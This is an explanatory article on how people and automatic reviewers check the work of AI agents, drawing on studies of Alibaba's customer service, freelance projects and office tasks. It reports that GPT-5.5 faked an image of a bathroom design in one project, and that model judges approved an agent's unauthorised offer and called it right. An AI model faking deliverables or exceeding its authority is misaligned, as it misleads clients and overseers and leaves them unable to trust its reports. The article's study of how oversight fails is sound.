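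Alibaba used software to select customer chats for human review, but the software was slow to recognise unhappy customers. Supervisors themselves chose 19% of the chats that people took over, before the software had flagged a problem. These earlier interventions were more successful, and a firm that let people review only what the software selected would have missed them.

Sometimes the agent itself selects what a person reviews. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the columnist M.G. Siegler describes using agents to tell him which emails need an answer. He turns down their draft replies, partly because reviewing them is tedious. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but after a few months he became comfortable leaving it to the agents. He is satisfied with the results, but if an agent wrongly ignores an email, he has no draft or prompt to check and may find out only when the sender complains.

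The volume of AI-generated text is already growing quickly at some companies. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025. Reading speed can't have increased nearly as much, though much of the text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, and OpenAI is far from a typical employer.

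### Supervisors, automatic reviewers and junior staff

One prediction is that office staff will mainly supervise agents. Microsoft's *AI at Work* predicts that everyone from interns to top executives will become an "agent boss". Some people already work this way. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex run at least three agents at once at some point each week. But OpenAI and Microsoft both sell agents, and running three agents doesn't show that a person is supervising any of them well.

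The Alibaba experiment is better evidence, because it measured what happened to customers. It supports a mixed job, in which the same people supervise the agent and do some of the work themselves. Wang and colleagues expect full-time supervisors to notice trouble sooner, but also to lose touch with customers' problems and become exhausted from constantly dealing with frustrated people. The experiment had no full-time supervisors, so it didn't test these predictions.

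AI could also take over most of the reviewing too. Anthropic's automatic check already did far better than people on clearly dangerous commands. The Center for AI Safety had a second agent criticise each freelance project until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out, and found that this improved the finished work.

Automatic reviewers are much less reliable when they decide whether work is good enough. The Center for AI Safety built one that matched human judgements of earlier agents, then tried it on newer agents. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. A reviewer had to open the 3D model to catch the fake, and the automatic reviewer was poor at that.

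Barres and colleagues found a similar weakness in judgements about office conduct. They asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them the list of requirements. Four of the five each objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In the television task, the models approved both runs with the unauthorised offer every time, and often described the offer as the right thing to do.

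When a model had the written requirements, its decisions matched the agreed judgement of human reviewers 97.8% of the time. Automatic review can therefore replace much of the reading, but people still have to decide and write down what the agent may promise, share or change. For the sales enquiry, one rule could be that only the sales manager can approve a discount. Somebody also has to update the rules and check a sample of the automatic reviewer's decisions.

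A third concern is that agents will take over the junior work that teaches people how to review. A new sales representative who answers hundreds of simple enquiries learns which customers have similar names and which promises cause trouble. If an agent answers those enquiries, the firm may have nobody who can check its answers once today's experienced staff leave.

Part of this argument has good support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, and people normally gain that skill by doing the work.

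It is less clear whether firms are removing that work. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The total doesn't show how many of those jobs were junior or involved agents, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Chen and colleagues' 2026 study of job advertisements, as summarised by Johnston and colleagues, found that demand and skill requirements were lower for jobs that AI can automate but higher for jobs where people work with it.

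The rising use of Codex at every level of seniority doesn't show that agents are doing more than automating entry-level tasks, although Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* takes it as a sign that they are. A senior manager who gives an agent the research she used to give an assistant counts as a senior user, but the assistant loses the practice.

There is no direct evidence yet that staff who learn their jobs alongside agents become worse reviewers. Testing this would mean following new employees for years and comparing those who did the routine work by hand with those who delegated it. In the meantime, a firm could have new representatives answer some enquiries themselves before they see the agent's version. This would take them longer, but the firm could compare the two answers to learn how often the agent, or the representative, misunderstands the customer.
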